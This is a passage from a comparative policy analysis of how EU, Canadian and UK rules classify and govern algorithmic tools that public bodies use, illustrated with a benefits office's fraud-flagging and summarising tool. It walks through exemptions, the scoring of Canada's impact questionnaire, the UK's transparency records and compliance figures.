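Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the entry relevant to the benefits office's fraud suggestions. The entry covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Unlike the American list, it does not mention fraud. The European Commission still classes a tool that flags applications for investigation as high-risk, even if a case handler then takes over, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

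The supplier could claim an exemption by arguing that the suggestions are preparatory, since they come before the official's assessment and the official makes the decision. The Commission would answer that a flag on a particular application evaluates that application, but its guidelines are not binding and a court might side with the supplier. However, if the tool uses a claimant's personal data to estimate how likely that claimant is to be cheating, it evaluates the person's reliability or behaviour. That is profiling, and the Act itself rules out every exemption for tools that do it.

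It is less certain whether a tool that examines only the paperwork is high-risk. The Commission would exempt one that spots incomplete forms and returns them to the applicant. A tool that finds the same invoice in two applications and refers both for investigation is harder to classify. It may not profile anyone, so the supplier could still argue that it doesn't materially influence the decision, although the Commission's example of fraud flagging suggests that it is high-risk.

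A supplier trying to avoid the rules could argue more convincingly that choosing whom to check is not the same as evaluating eligibility. If that is right, the tool is not on the list. The profiling rule would not apply, because it only blocks exemptions, and the supplier would not have to document or register anything. The Commission's reading is more sensible, given how much a fraud check can affect a family's income, but it depends on an interpretation of the entry rather than its wording.

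The summary function would probably be exempt if the supplier sold it separately and officials had to read the application before deciding. It would lose the exemption if the summaries also included comments on the case, such as that an applicant's income looks implausible. But the office bought one tool, and if the summary and the fraud suggestions feed the same decision, the Commission would treat them as a single high-risk system. Under OMB's rules, the office could label the two functions differently.

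### The supplier classifies and the office inherits the result

The Act calls the supplier the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". A public body counts as the provider if it puts the system into service under its own name, even if a contractor developed it. To determine a system's intended purpose, the European Commission considers the instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. A provider therefore cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its marketing encourages them. This matters most for general-purpose assistants.

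If the benefits office buys a high-risk system, it has duties of its own:

1. Before first use, the office carries out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. It describes how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what the office will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the national authority.
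2. Under Article 49, the office registers itself and its use of the system in the EU database, with a summary of the assessment. Police, migration and border authorities register in a section that the public cannot see.
3. During use, the office follows the supplier's instructions, assigns competent staff to oversee the system and keeps its logs for at least six months. It tells people when the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.

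Article 27's assessment requirement covers public bodies and private firms that provide public services, but not the listed uses in critical infrastructure. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council made the assessment easier. A public body may now refer to its existing data protection assessment or copy parts of it, and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, must provide a questionnaire and an accompanying automated tool.

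The duty to tell people is the sort of safeguard that OMB removed in 2025. In Europe, too, that duty depends on how the tool is classified. If the supplier exempts the tool, these rules do not require the office to do the assessment or notify people. The office may still choose to test the tool for bias, and a new Article 4a lets it use sensitive personal data for this where strictly necessary, though the article does not require testing.

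An office can also become the provider by accident. If it takes a system that is not high-risk and uses it for a listed purpose, Article 25 gives it the provider's obligations. This would happen, for example, if an office bought a summarising program and started using it to rank claimants. The original supplier must then hand over documents and give technical help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the office has all the duties and possibly little of the information it needs to meet them.

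### Correcting a wrong classification

Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, can overrule a supplier's claim that its system is exempt. An authority with sufficient reason to doubt an exemption must evaluate the system and, if it finds the system high-risk, require the supplier to bring it into compliance (activeMind.legal, *Article 80*). A supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the requirements can be fined. But each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined, so an agency that built a tool and exempted it may face little financial risk.

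Anyone who thinks a supplier has broken the rules can complain to the authority. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documents through it. If a supplier builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office usually supervises the supplier, but national authorities still supervise the public body that uses the system.

People can challenge an exemption only if they know it exists. The Commission's 2025 Omnibus proposal would have stopped requiring suppliers to register exempt systems. The European Parliament and Council restored the requirement but shortened the entry. It still includes the system's purpose and the exemption claimed, but no longer includes a summary of the supplier's reasons or the list of countries where the system is available. A claimants' group will be able to see that a supplier called a tool "preparatory", but only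 the authorities will be able to get the supplier's reasons.

If a supplier considers its system off the list, the database has no entry for it. An authority checking the database for mistakes would therefore find doubtful exemptions more easily than doubtful claims that a tool was never covered. For the benefits office's fraud suggestions, a claim that the tool was never covered is more plausible than a claim that it is exempt.

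### The position in late 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the amending law was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. Article 6 was also postponed, except for the Commission's duty to write guidelines, so suppliers do not yet have to justify an exemption.

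The rules may apply to public bodies even later. A system on the market before the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, as are copies of the same model sold later. For high-risk systems meant for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. If the benefits office installs its tool in early 2027 and the supplier doesn't significantly change the design, claimants could go more than three years without the Act's high-risk safeguards.

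The guidelines are also unfinished. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the compliance software firm Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation on its May draft to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not seem to have appeared by early December. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably use it as a starting point.

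### The case for a list in law

The main advantage of a legal list is that it gives the organisation with the most to gain from a lighter label less room to choose it. The benefits office cannot remove the label by insisting that its staff make the real decisions. A supplier can find out its duties before it builds anything, and they should be the same in Lisbon and Helsinki because the classification applies uniformly across the EU.

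A list is also easier to enforce. A regulator can compare a supplier's brochure with Annex III, but it would need to observe a benefits office for weeks to learn whether officials rely on a score. If the supplier claims an exemption, the regulator has a document to check. Changes to the list go through a public legal procedure, so an official facing a deadline cannot make them quietly.

These advantages are strongest for tools that profile people, because their purpose and function are enough to determine the label. They are weaker for summaries, searches and other supporting tools, because whether these are exempt depends on how much they influence a decision. Suppliers also have their own motive to claim an exemption. Europe adds a written reason and an outside authority that can reject it, but neither has been tested in practice yet.

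### The case for delay and lighter duties

Supporters of the delay had a serious practical argument. The European Parliament and Council noted that the technical standards meant to show suppliers how to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. The Commission had also missed its deadline for the classification guidelines. If the duties had started on 2 August 2026, suppliers would have had to spend money on compliance without knowing what regulators would accept, and some might have withdrawn useful tools from public services. Each country's authorities might also have filled the gaps differently, making the list much less predictable.

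In its original proposal, the Commission promised clear, simple and "innovation-friendly" implementation and tied the new start dates to the readiness of standards and other support. Governments wanted more certainty. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland asked for fixed, predictable extensions, and the final law has fixed dates. Suppliers can plan for a fixed date, although the standards might be late again.

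There is also a reasonable case for lighter paperwork. An exempt system is by definition one that should not pose a significant risk, and a small firm that sells form-sorting software gains little from publishing an explanation of why it is harmless. The Commission would have ended registration for such systems altogether, which would have saved suppliers some work but left outsiders with no way to find a wrongly exempted tool. Keeping a short entry was a fair compromise, although it dropped the summary of reasons, which was probably the most useful part.

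The argument for delay is weakest for the public bodies that use these systems. Suppliers may need a standard to know how accurate their models must be, but a benefits office doesn't need one to write down whom its tool affects, what could go wrong and how a claimant can complain. The Omnibus still postponed that assessment by the same sixteen months.

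## Canada: what score does a questionnaire give?

Canada already requires an assessment like the one Europe has postponed. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, a federal department must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before it launches a system that helps to decide people's cases. The total score from the answers puts the system in one of four levels. The department must publish the results and meet the duties for that level.

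The directive comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees how the government runs itself. Its staff, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, maintain the questionnaire. Any contribution to a decision brings a system under the directive, and the size of the contribution can affect only the score. Departments therefore do not have to decide whether an output is a principal basis for a decision, as in the United States, or materially influences one, as in Europe.

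### Which systems the directive covers

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system must meet five conditions:

1. One of about 97 federal institutions uses it.
2. The institution developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
3. It plays a part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect the legal rights, privileges or interests of a person or business.
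4. It assists or replaces human judgement.
5. It is in production, so its outputs affect real cases.

A system can be covered even if an official makes the final decision. The government's examples of covered systems include one that summarises a client's information for an officer deciding eligibility, one that estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, and a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. Both functions of the benefits office's tool are therefore covered.

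The directive covers more than AI. It includes hand-written rules that rest on somebody's judgement, but not a program that only applies an age limit set by regulation. An office that flags claims with its own hand-written rules would have to complete the questionnaire, unlike its American counterpart. The directive also covers pilots whose outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, which the United States can exempt.

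The directive does not cover spam filters, programs that check whether a form is complete, or chatbots that direct people to government websites. Some other exemptions matter more. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of the statute that set it up, so the directive does not apply to a tool it uses to pick taxpayers for an audit. National security systems are also exempt, though the government urges departments to comply as far as secrecy allows. A system from before April 2020 stays exempt until the department significantly changes what the system does or whom it affects, and routine retraining does not count. This could exempt many systems, since federal use of AI goes back to 1994.

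### How answers become points

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, last updated in May 2026, describes 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the steps a department takes to reduce risk. A 2024 version of the page described 51 and 34.

The risk questions fall into six areas, and their points add up to the raw impact score:

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the department describes |
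|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, the groups it serves, whether anyone could exploit the system |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do and who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether the algorithm can explain its outputs and whether it keeps learning in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision the system makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, income and the environment, and whether they are reversible |
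| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, steps against bias |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The mitigation questions produce a separate score of up to 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10 of them. The other 67 are for measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy, such as audit trails and a way to challenge decisions.

The two scores then combine as follows:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
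- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the current score is the raw impact score minus 15%.
- The current score, as a percentage of 169, gives the level: 0 to 25% is Level I, 26 to 50% is Level II, 51 to 75% is Level III and 76 to 100% is Level IV.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department needs at least 62 mitigation points for the discount. The published ranges use whole percentages, so a current score of 85 or 86 falls between Levels II and III unless its percentage is rounded.

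The result depends on the weights as much as on the answers. Questions about data account for almost a third of the possible points, while the one question about the kind of decision accounts for less than 5%. Because the points are added together, low risk in one area can offset high risk in another. A system that earned the maximum for its decision and for every impact question, and nothing elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 35.5%, which is Level II. A real system with such severe effects would almost certainly earn points in other areas too, but the published scoring rules have no override that lets one very serious answer raise the level by itself.

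### The benefits office's tool, scored

The points for each answer are in the questionnaire's open-source code. A sample on the Inter-American Development Bank's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page stores one "Yes" as "item1-3" and the matching "No" as "item2-0", which suggests that the "Yes" scores three points and the "No" scores none. The area scores below are invented for illustration, but the maximums, the discount and the cut-offs are real.

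| Area | The office's answers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Many claimants are poor or disabled, and some may try to game the tool | 12 of 22 |
| System | A vendor built it, and it supports officials without replacing them | 7 of 17 |
| Algorithm | The vendor can explain the fraud suggestions only in part | 9 of 15 |
| Decision | It supports decisions about access to benefits | 4 of 8 |
| Impact | A wrong suggestion can delay a payment for weeks, but the office can put it right | 22 of 52 |
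| Data | It uses personal and financial information from several sources | 30 of 55 |
| Total | | 84 of 169 |

If the office also has 50 mitigation points, it gets no discount. The tool's score is 84 out of 169, or 49.7%, so it is at Level II.

Now suppose a colleague who handles complaints points out that wrongly delayed payments have sometimes taken months to restart. The office changes one answer in the impact area, which adds three points.

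| Version | Raw impact score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 84 | 50 | 84 | 49.7% | II |
| Delays can last months | 87 | 50 | 87 | 51.5% | III |
| Delays can last months, with more safeguards | 87 | 61 | 87 | 51.5% | III |
| Delays can last months, with one more mitigation point | 87 | 62 | 73.95 | 43.8% | II |

The last mitigation point lowers the score by 13 points, and the eleven before it have no effect. This deduction can lower a system by at most one level. In this part of the scale, it turns Level III into Level II for raw scores up to 99. At the top, it can turn Level IV into Level III for raw scores up to 149.

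The score reduction gives the department a reason to plan safeguards early, and 80% of the available points is a demanding target. But some of the measures that earn points, such as a way to challenge a decision, are compulsory anyway. The department can therefore qualify for lighter requirements partly by promising to do things it already has to do.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for mitigation questions, because a department should not get credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On risk questions, though, an office that knows less about its tool can end up with fewer duties. If the vendor refuses to explain how its algorithm works and the office enters "unknown" for a question that would have added three points, the score falls from 87 to 84 and the tool returns to Level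 II. The Secretariat does expect every question to have an answer, and may request evidence.

Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that it still describes the system they built. They must also update it when the system's functions or scope change. An older version of the Government of Canada's online form, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, showed users a running score as they answered, kept their answers on their own computers, and let them repeat the questionnaire as often as they liked. These features can help a team see which design choices carry the most risk, but they can also show a team which answer to change to get a lower impact level.

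### What each level requires

The table follows the April 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* and, for the number of reviewers, the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025).

| Duty | How it rises with the level |
|---|---|
| Peer review | None at Level I, at least one expert at Levels II and III, at least two at Level IV. The department publishes the review or a summary |
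| Notice | None at Level I, a plain-language notice wherever people use the service at Level II, and a published description of the system as well at Levels III and IV |
| Explanation | At Level I, a published explanation of common results. At the higher levels, an explanation to each client whom the department refuses a benefit or service |
| Human involvement | At Levels I and II the system may decide without a person. At Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision |
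| Staff training | None at Level I, documentation at Level II, courses at Level III, and recurring courses with proof of completion at Level IV |
| Approval to operate | None at Levels I and II, the department's top civil servant at Level III, the Treasury Board at Level IV |

Even at Level I, a department must publish its assessment, consult its lawyers, test the system for bias, monitor the outcomes and tell clients how they can challenge a decision.

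For the benefits office, the three points between Levels II and III matter mostly for the future. An official already decides every claim, so Level III's requirement for a human decision would change nothing at first. At Level II, the directive would let the office stop using officials for some claims, though that change of function would require a new assessment. Level III would not allow this change, and the head of the department would have to approve the tool before launch.

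### What the latest review changed

The Secretariat reviews the directive every two years or so. Its proposals for the most recent round are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The proposals would:

- make the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, a senior civil servant, approve the assessment before publication
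- make departments send the Secretariat a summary, before launch, of how the system complies, and have the Secretariat publish an overview every year
- extend the directive to the Agents of Parliament, independent watchdogs such as the auditor general and the privacy commissioner
- require tests for breaches of human rights, and records of complaints and of cases where staff overrule the system
- add questions to the assessment, including whether any variable could stand in for a protected characteristic such as race
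- drop the duty to release the government's own source code

A companion proposal would have listed unacceptable uses in a separate directive. One was police action against people based only on a predicted probability of crime.

At least some of these proposals were adopted. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's current page on the questionnaire says that departments must approve their assessments, and it mentions a second reporting duty with the same number as the proposed compliance summary. The questionnaire has also grown, as the Secretariat planned. The revised directive dates from June 2025, and *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide by the consultancy Button, says existing systems must comply by 24 June 2026.

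### The case for a score

A Canadian department has to answer questions about who its clients are, what happens to them if the system is wrong, how long the harm lasts and where the data came from. The questionnaire makes it harder to settle a label with one convenient sentence, such as a claim that staff make the real decision. The questions and their weights are the same for every department, so two departments that describe similar tools in the same way get the same level. If the levels differ, a reader can look for the answers that caused the difference.

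The assessment is public, and so are the scoring method and the code, which means that outsiders can do the arithmetic themselves.

Graded duties also make covering too much less of a problem. When there is only one demanding tier, people have a reason to argue that borderline tools fall outside it. Canada's directive can include simple summaries and hand-written rules because a modest tool that helps an official doesn't have to meet the full set of duties. OMB's single threshold makes it simpler to choose a label, but tools near the line are subject to either all of the duties or none.

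The scores look more precise than the evidence supports. Nobody has shown that a system with 87 points is more dangerous than one with 84, and the Secretariat set the weights by judgement after consultation. The best defence of the scores is that every other scheme also needs such judgements, and Canada publishes its own so that people can criticise them.

### What the public record shows

One published assessment covers a tool quite similar to the running example, machine-learning software that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the tool, the department reported a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which gave Level I with no discount. The department prioritizes active claims, and officers recalculate a client's file if the client inquires, which suggests that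 some files are otherwise recalculated late or not at all.

At Level I, the directive requires no peer review and no notice. A client whose file the software has ranked as low priority can have it recalculated on request, but may have no reason to ask. The department's score of 30 points may well be right, since the stakes in a single recalculation could be small. The department completed an older questionnaire, so the score does not translate exactly to the current scale.

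The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* also includes assessments for a mental health benefit for veterans and for ArriveCAN, the app that checked travellers' proof of vaccination. There is no official tally of assessments by level, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether most systems are rated Level I or whether many score just below a threshold.

The number of systems that should have an assessment is also unclear. In a consultation paper, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2022) reported more than 300 AI projects in 2019–20, across 80% of federal institutions. The federal government launched its first public AI register on 28 November 2025. It covers 42 institutions and more than 400 systems, from early research to tools in daily use, and leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, according to the Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses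 in federal government* (2025).

In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, law professor Teresa Scassa counts 409 entries with 23 data fields each, including the system's purpose, its developer, whether it uses personal information and whether users know about it. She points out that the entries do not link to the assessments, and adds that departments are supposed to publish their assessments on the government's portal "(and some are)". Her last remark is one well-informed reader's observation, not a measured rate, but it means a missing assessment is hard to interpret, because the system may be outside the directive or the department may not have done the work.

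Dividing the number of assessments by 409 would not show what share of the systems that need an assessment have one. The register includes research projects and retired systems, which may not need an assessment, and it leaves out rule-based programs that are not AI but may need one. Someone would have to go through the entries and find the systems in production that contribute to decisions about people. According to the Government of Canada's description of the dataset, officials assembled it from existing sources, including published assessments, answers to questions in Parliament and access-to-information requests, so it could be missing systems that never appeared in any of them.

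The register should improve. The government consulted the public between January and March 2026, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, and was due to publish what it heard in the autumn. A government progress update listed the draft of a second version as on schedule in June, with publication due by the end of 2026. Links to the assessments, which Scassa recommends, would make the gaps much easier to find, and adding each system's impact level would also help.

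### Who checks the answers

The obvious objection to the questionnaire is that each department answers it about its own system. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group, compared it with assessment tools from Dubai and a university in Ghana and noted that all of them rely on self-assessment. Some questions are worded loosely enough that a manager who expects a delay to be brief can honestly describe it as brief.

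The government's main check on the answers is peer review. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guide, reviewers start by comparing the answers with the evidence to confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that calls for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience, and they must declare conflicts of interest. The guide counts payment for the review as a possible conflict. It suggests allowing one to three months for a review and warns departments against reviewing each other's systems.

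Peer review is a better check than most American agencies have, but the department still chooses the reviewers, and the guide only recommends picking them from outside the department. Reviewers also do not have to reproduce the system's outputs. Peer review begins at Level II, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I never has to find a reviewer, and peer review does not catch the mistake that would matter most. A department that understates a Level III system as Level II would still need one expert to review it.

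For Level I, the government relies on the senior official's approval, the compliance summary and the Secretariat, which oversees compliance and can recommend a correction. When the Secretariat proposed the first two measures in 2024, it said the aim was to "increase and verify departmental compliance", so it evidently thought existing checks were not enough. The Treasury Board decides the consequences of breaking the directive. Mabkhout, a legal scholar who uses the directive as a case study, says that government directives in general lack truly binding legal force.

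The remaining check is publication. A claimants' group probably knows better than the benefits office how long payment delays last, so it can dispute the office's statement that a delayed payment causes only brief harm. But the group can read that statement only if the office has published the assessment.

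## United Kingdom: publish a record of the tool instead of assigning a tier

The United Kingdom relies mainly on publication, which Canada uses to back up other checks. A central government department that uses an algorithm in decisions about the public must describe it in a record on GOV.UK, the government's website, following the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The department does not assign the tool a risk tier, and publishing the record does not oblige it to test the tool or offer an appeal.

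The standard grew out of a review of bias in algorithms by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. According to a UK government press release, the centre wanted to require transparency from public bodies that use algorithms to support significant decisions about individuals. The government launched the standard as a pilot in November 2021. In Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), the standard's designers called choosing which tools to cover a prominent challenge.

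### Which tools need a record

Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a department must publish a record for an algorithmic tool that does either of these things:

- has a significant influence on a decision-making process with public effect
- interacts directly with the general public

The government defines "significant influence" broadly. A tool qualifies if it meaningfully assists a decision, and one that only sorts or scores cases within a longer process can also qualify. OMB used similar wording, "significantly influence", in its 2024 presumption and dropped it a year later. To judge "public effect", departments consider whether the process materially affects people or organisations, has a legal or economic impact on them, or affects their rights or their eligibility for a programme. Processing the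 text of people's applications or complaints also counts.

The term "algorithmic tool" covers statistical models and other complex algorithms as well as AI. The government does not say how complex an algorithm must be, so it is unclear whether an office that flags claims with a few hand-written rules needs a record.

The same software can need a record in one office and not in another. Text recognition is out of scope when an archive uses it to digitise old documents, but in scope when a department uses it to read paper application forms, because applicants whose handwriting it reads badly might do worse. Forecasts of demand for a service are usually out of scope because they are not used in decisions about particular people.

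Some of the government's examples are debatable. It puts out of scope an algorithm that decides whether two records belong to the same person, for instance to clean up a database. If the algorithm merges the files of two claimants with similar names, one of them could lose money, even though nobody saw the clean-up as a decision. A careful department might still publish a record, but others could cite the example as a reason not to.

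### Who must publish, and what they may withhold

The government announced on 6 February 2024 that the standard would be mandatory, and began the rollout in March. The first phase covered sixteen ministerial departments and HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority. The second covers the remaining departments, plus agencies and other arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Official accounts differ on when the duty began. A minister dated it from February 2024 in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), while the Scottish Government's *Data on Information pertaining to its Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* gives January 2025.

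The duty to publish covers the Ministry of Defence, whose US counterpart files no inventory, and the tax authority, whose Canadian counterpart is exempt. It does not cover bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, such as the intelligence agencies.

The largest gap is outside central government. According to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, the standard is only recommended for the wider public sector, which includes local councils and police forces. When someone asked for every record police forces had submitted, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* listed two, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley Police and one from West Midlands Police. Some councils publish voluntarily. For example, Camden Council in London has a record for a tool that finds tenants who are falling behind on rent.

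To decide what to withhold, a department imagines a freedom of information request for the complete record and publishes whatever it would release in reply. If it would black out some details, it removes them or describes them more vaguely, and the government recommends giving the reason. If it would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. The government expects this to be rare.

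A fraud tool's record can reasonably be vague, because a dishonest claimant who knew which signals the tool looked for could avoid them. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for vagueness. The government tells departments to apply the commercial exemption carefully and to warn suppliers, when inviting bids, that they will have to accept this level of openness.

### What a record contains

Each record has two tiers, which indicate the level of detail rather than risk. In the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* (2021), Tier 1 is a plain summary for the general public, and Tier 2 is for readers such as journalists, researchers and campaign groups. Departments complete both for every tool.

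The table summarises Tier 2 as it appears in the UK government's guidance to departments, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023). A May 2025 version of the template reorganised the questions about data and made the form easier to use for bought-in tools and language models.

| Part | What the department describes |
|---|---|
| Ownership | The team, the senior official accountable for the tool, and any supplier's role |
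| Rationale | The tool's purpose and expected benefits, how staff did the job before, and what alternatives they considered |
| Decision process | What the tool shows staff, how they review it, how many decisions it affects, staff training, and appeals |
| Technical details | The type of model, its performance, any fairness tests, and the data, including sensitive characteristics |
| Risks | Impact assessments, with a summary or link, and each foreseeable risk with the steps taken against it |

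The guidance gives the invented example of a council that uses an algorithm to allocate about 3,000 secondary school places a year. In the risk section, the council says the tool's estimate of a child's journey to school may be wrong, but that families can check it before places are allocated. Nobody scores the risk or compares it with a threshold, and a council with a much more dangerous tool would fill in the same section.

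Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have gathered the information. The officials who run the standard then check that the language is clear and no field is missing. According to the guidance, this check is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself", so publication on GOV.UK does not mean that central government has judged the tool safe.

A record is due once a tool reaches its pilot stage, whereas the American rules have an exemption for pilots. Teams should also check their records every few months and mark a tool as retired when they stop using it.

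### What determines the safeguards instead

British departments apply safeguards to AI under several separate rules, but none of these rules gives a tool a label that other departments would recognise.

Data protection law comes closest to creating a high-risk tier. A department must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to pose a high risk to people. The department judges the risk itself, and the rule does not apply to a tool that uses no personal data. Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must also consider how their work affects people with characteristics such as a disability or a particular ethnic background. Many write an equality impact assessment to show they have done this, but the Act prescribes no format. The published record has a place for both assessments.

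The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the separate rules for decisions made entirely by machine. Previously, people had a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The Act gives organisations more freedom to make such decisions if they tell the person, let them comment, and allow them to contest the result and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. When MPs asked how citizens could challenge decisions made with AI's help, officials pointed to the rights in this legislation, then still a bill.

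But those rights do not cover most such decisions, because they apply only when no human is meaningfully involved. If an official reads a machine's summary and approves a refusal, the claimant would have to argue that the official's involvement was not meaningful. This is much the same dispute as the American one over "principal basis", but here the claimant has to raise it, and the claimant usually knows least about how the office works.

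For other matters, departments rely on guidance and their own reviews. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* cites the AI Playbook, a government handbook, as an example of the guidance that safeguards AI projects. For risk assessment, the guidance on records refers teams to the Orange Book, the Treasury's general risk management manual. Two departments can follow all this advice and still require different approvals for the same tool.

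The centre of government does rate departments' requests for digital spending. According to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), a department whose request rates "high" on the Risk and Importance Framework must explain how it will comply with the standard. If it says it will not comply, it must explain why, but the request is not automatically rejected. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) adds that the framework now identifies AI projects, and that officials check for compliance with the standard whenever AI spending exceeds certain thresholds. This gives the centre some leverage over expensive tools, but a small team that builds a tool cheaply from existing budgets may never go through the process. The rating also applies only to the spending request, so it does not set duties for the tool in use.

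### The benefits office's tool under the scope test

Both functions of the benefits office's tool are in scope, and this is much easier to establish than under the US or EU rules. The fraud suggestions meet the first condition because they sort cases within a process that affects people's eligibility for a programme. The government's list of examples includes a tool that summarises text from the public for officials who then make decisions, so the summaries count too. The office does not have to work out whether staff open the original application, because meaningful assistance is enough.

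The office would publish one record covering both functions. It would have to explain how officials use the suggestions, how many claims the tool handles and how claimants can appeal. It would be allowed to describe the data behind the fraud suggestions only in broad terms, to keep people from gaming them. The technical section would report "any" fairness evaluation the office had done, but the standard would not require it to do one. The office would not have to tell a claimant that software had picked out her case, though she could look up the record on GOV.UK if she knew it existed.

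Whether an office must publish a record also depends on who runs it. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most benefits, must publish one, but a local council that uses the same tool for its own support schemes can choose whether to.

### How many records departments have published

The number of records has grown quickly from a very low base:

- **March 2024:** seven, according to Computer Weekly.
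- **January 2025:** 33, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025), a report by the MPs who scrutinise public spending.
- **May 2025:** 59, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), which includes records from councils and devolved governments.
- **July 2025:** more than 70, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025).
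- **By August 2026:** 136 from 73 public bodies, according to the Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, an outside compilation of the official records.

The early figures suggest that most departments had not complied. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), a report by the public spending watchdog, found 74 AI uses deployed in the bodies it surveyed, when the site held seven records. Only eight of 32 bodies told the auditors that they were always or usually compliant. Those 32 were probably the bodies that had deployed AI, since 37% of the survey's 87 respondents had done so. Seven out of 74 can't be read as a compliance rate, because some of the 74 uses may have been out of scope and the standard was voluntary until the month before the auditors reported.

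The Public Accounts Committee concluded a year later that slow progress on transparency was jeopardising public trust. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then responsible for the standard, agreed that departments should publish more. It set a target of publishing records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover arm's-length bodies or tools that departments had failed to identify.

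Nobody can say how complete the 136 records are. In the same answer that cites the AI Playbook, the minister acknowledges that no single mandatory mechanism exists for counting every tool in operation. The British total is about half the number of AI uses that the US health department alone reported in 2024, although American inventories also include minor uses that would not need a British record.

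Other registers show some of what the official one leaves out. Scottish ministers have made Scotland's own AI register mandatory. The Scottish Government says that public bodies must record all AI use that is not centrally delivered, including systems still under development, and that the public can comment on the entries. People can therefore learn of a Scottish system before it affects anyone, while the UK standard doesn't require a record until the pilot. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, keeps a register called Tracking Automated Government, which draws partly on freedom of information requests. It can include tools for which no department has filed a record, but only if someone outside government already suspected that a tool was in use and asked about it.

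### The case for disclosure without tiers

A British department has little reason to play down a tool it has already decided to record, because the description doesn't change the department's duties. In the other three systems, describing a tool as preparatory or advisory can spare an agency or supplier months of work. Writing the record also takes only a few hours per tool.

Outsiders also get the same kinds of information about every recorded tool, however serious the department thinks it is. For example, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency has published a record for software that helps it choose which vehicle-testing garages to visit. A garage owner can read the agency's answers about performance and appeals, which American inventories cover only for high-impact uses, and disagree with the agency about how serious the tool is.

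Officials also expect the standard's records to help senior managers understand the tools they are accountable for and to reveal problems early. According to a UK government press release, the records show that trained staff make the final decision whenever civil servants use algorithms to decide faster. The departments wrote these descriptions of their own tools, and nobody checked them independently before publication. Still, the records give a union or a claimants' group a specific statement to dispute.

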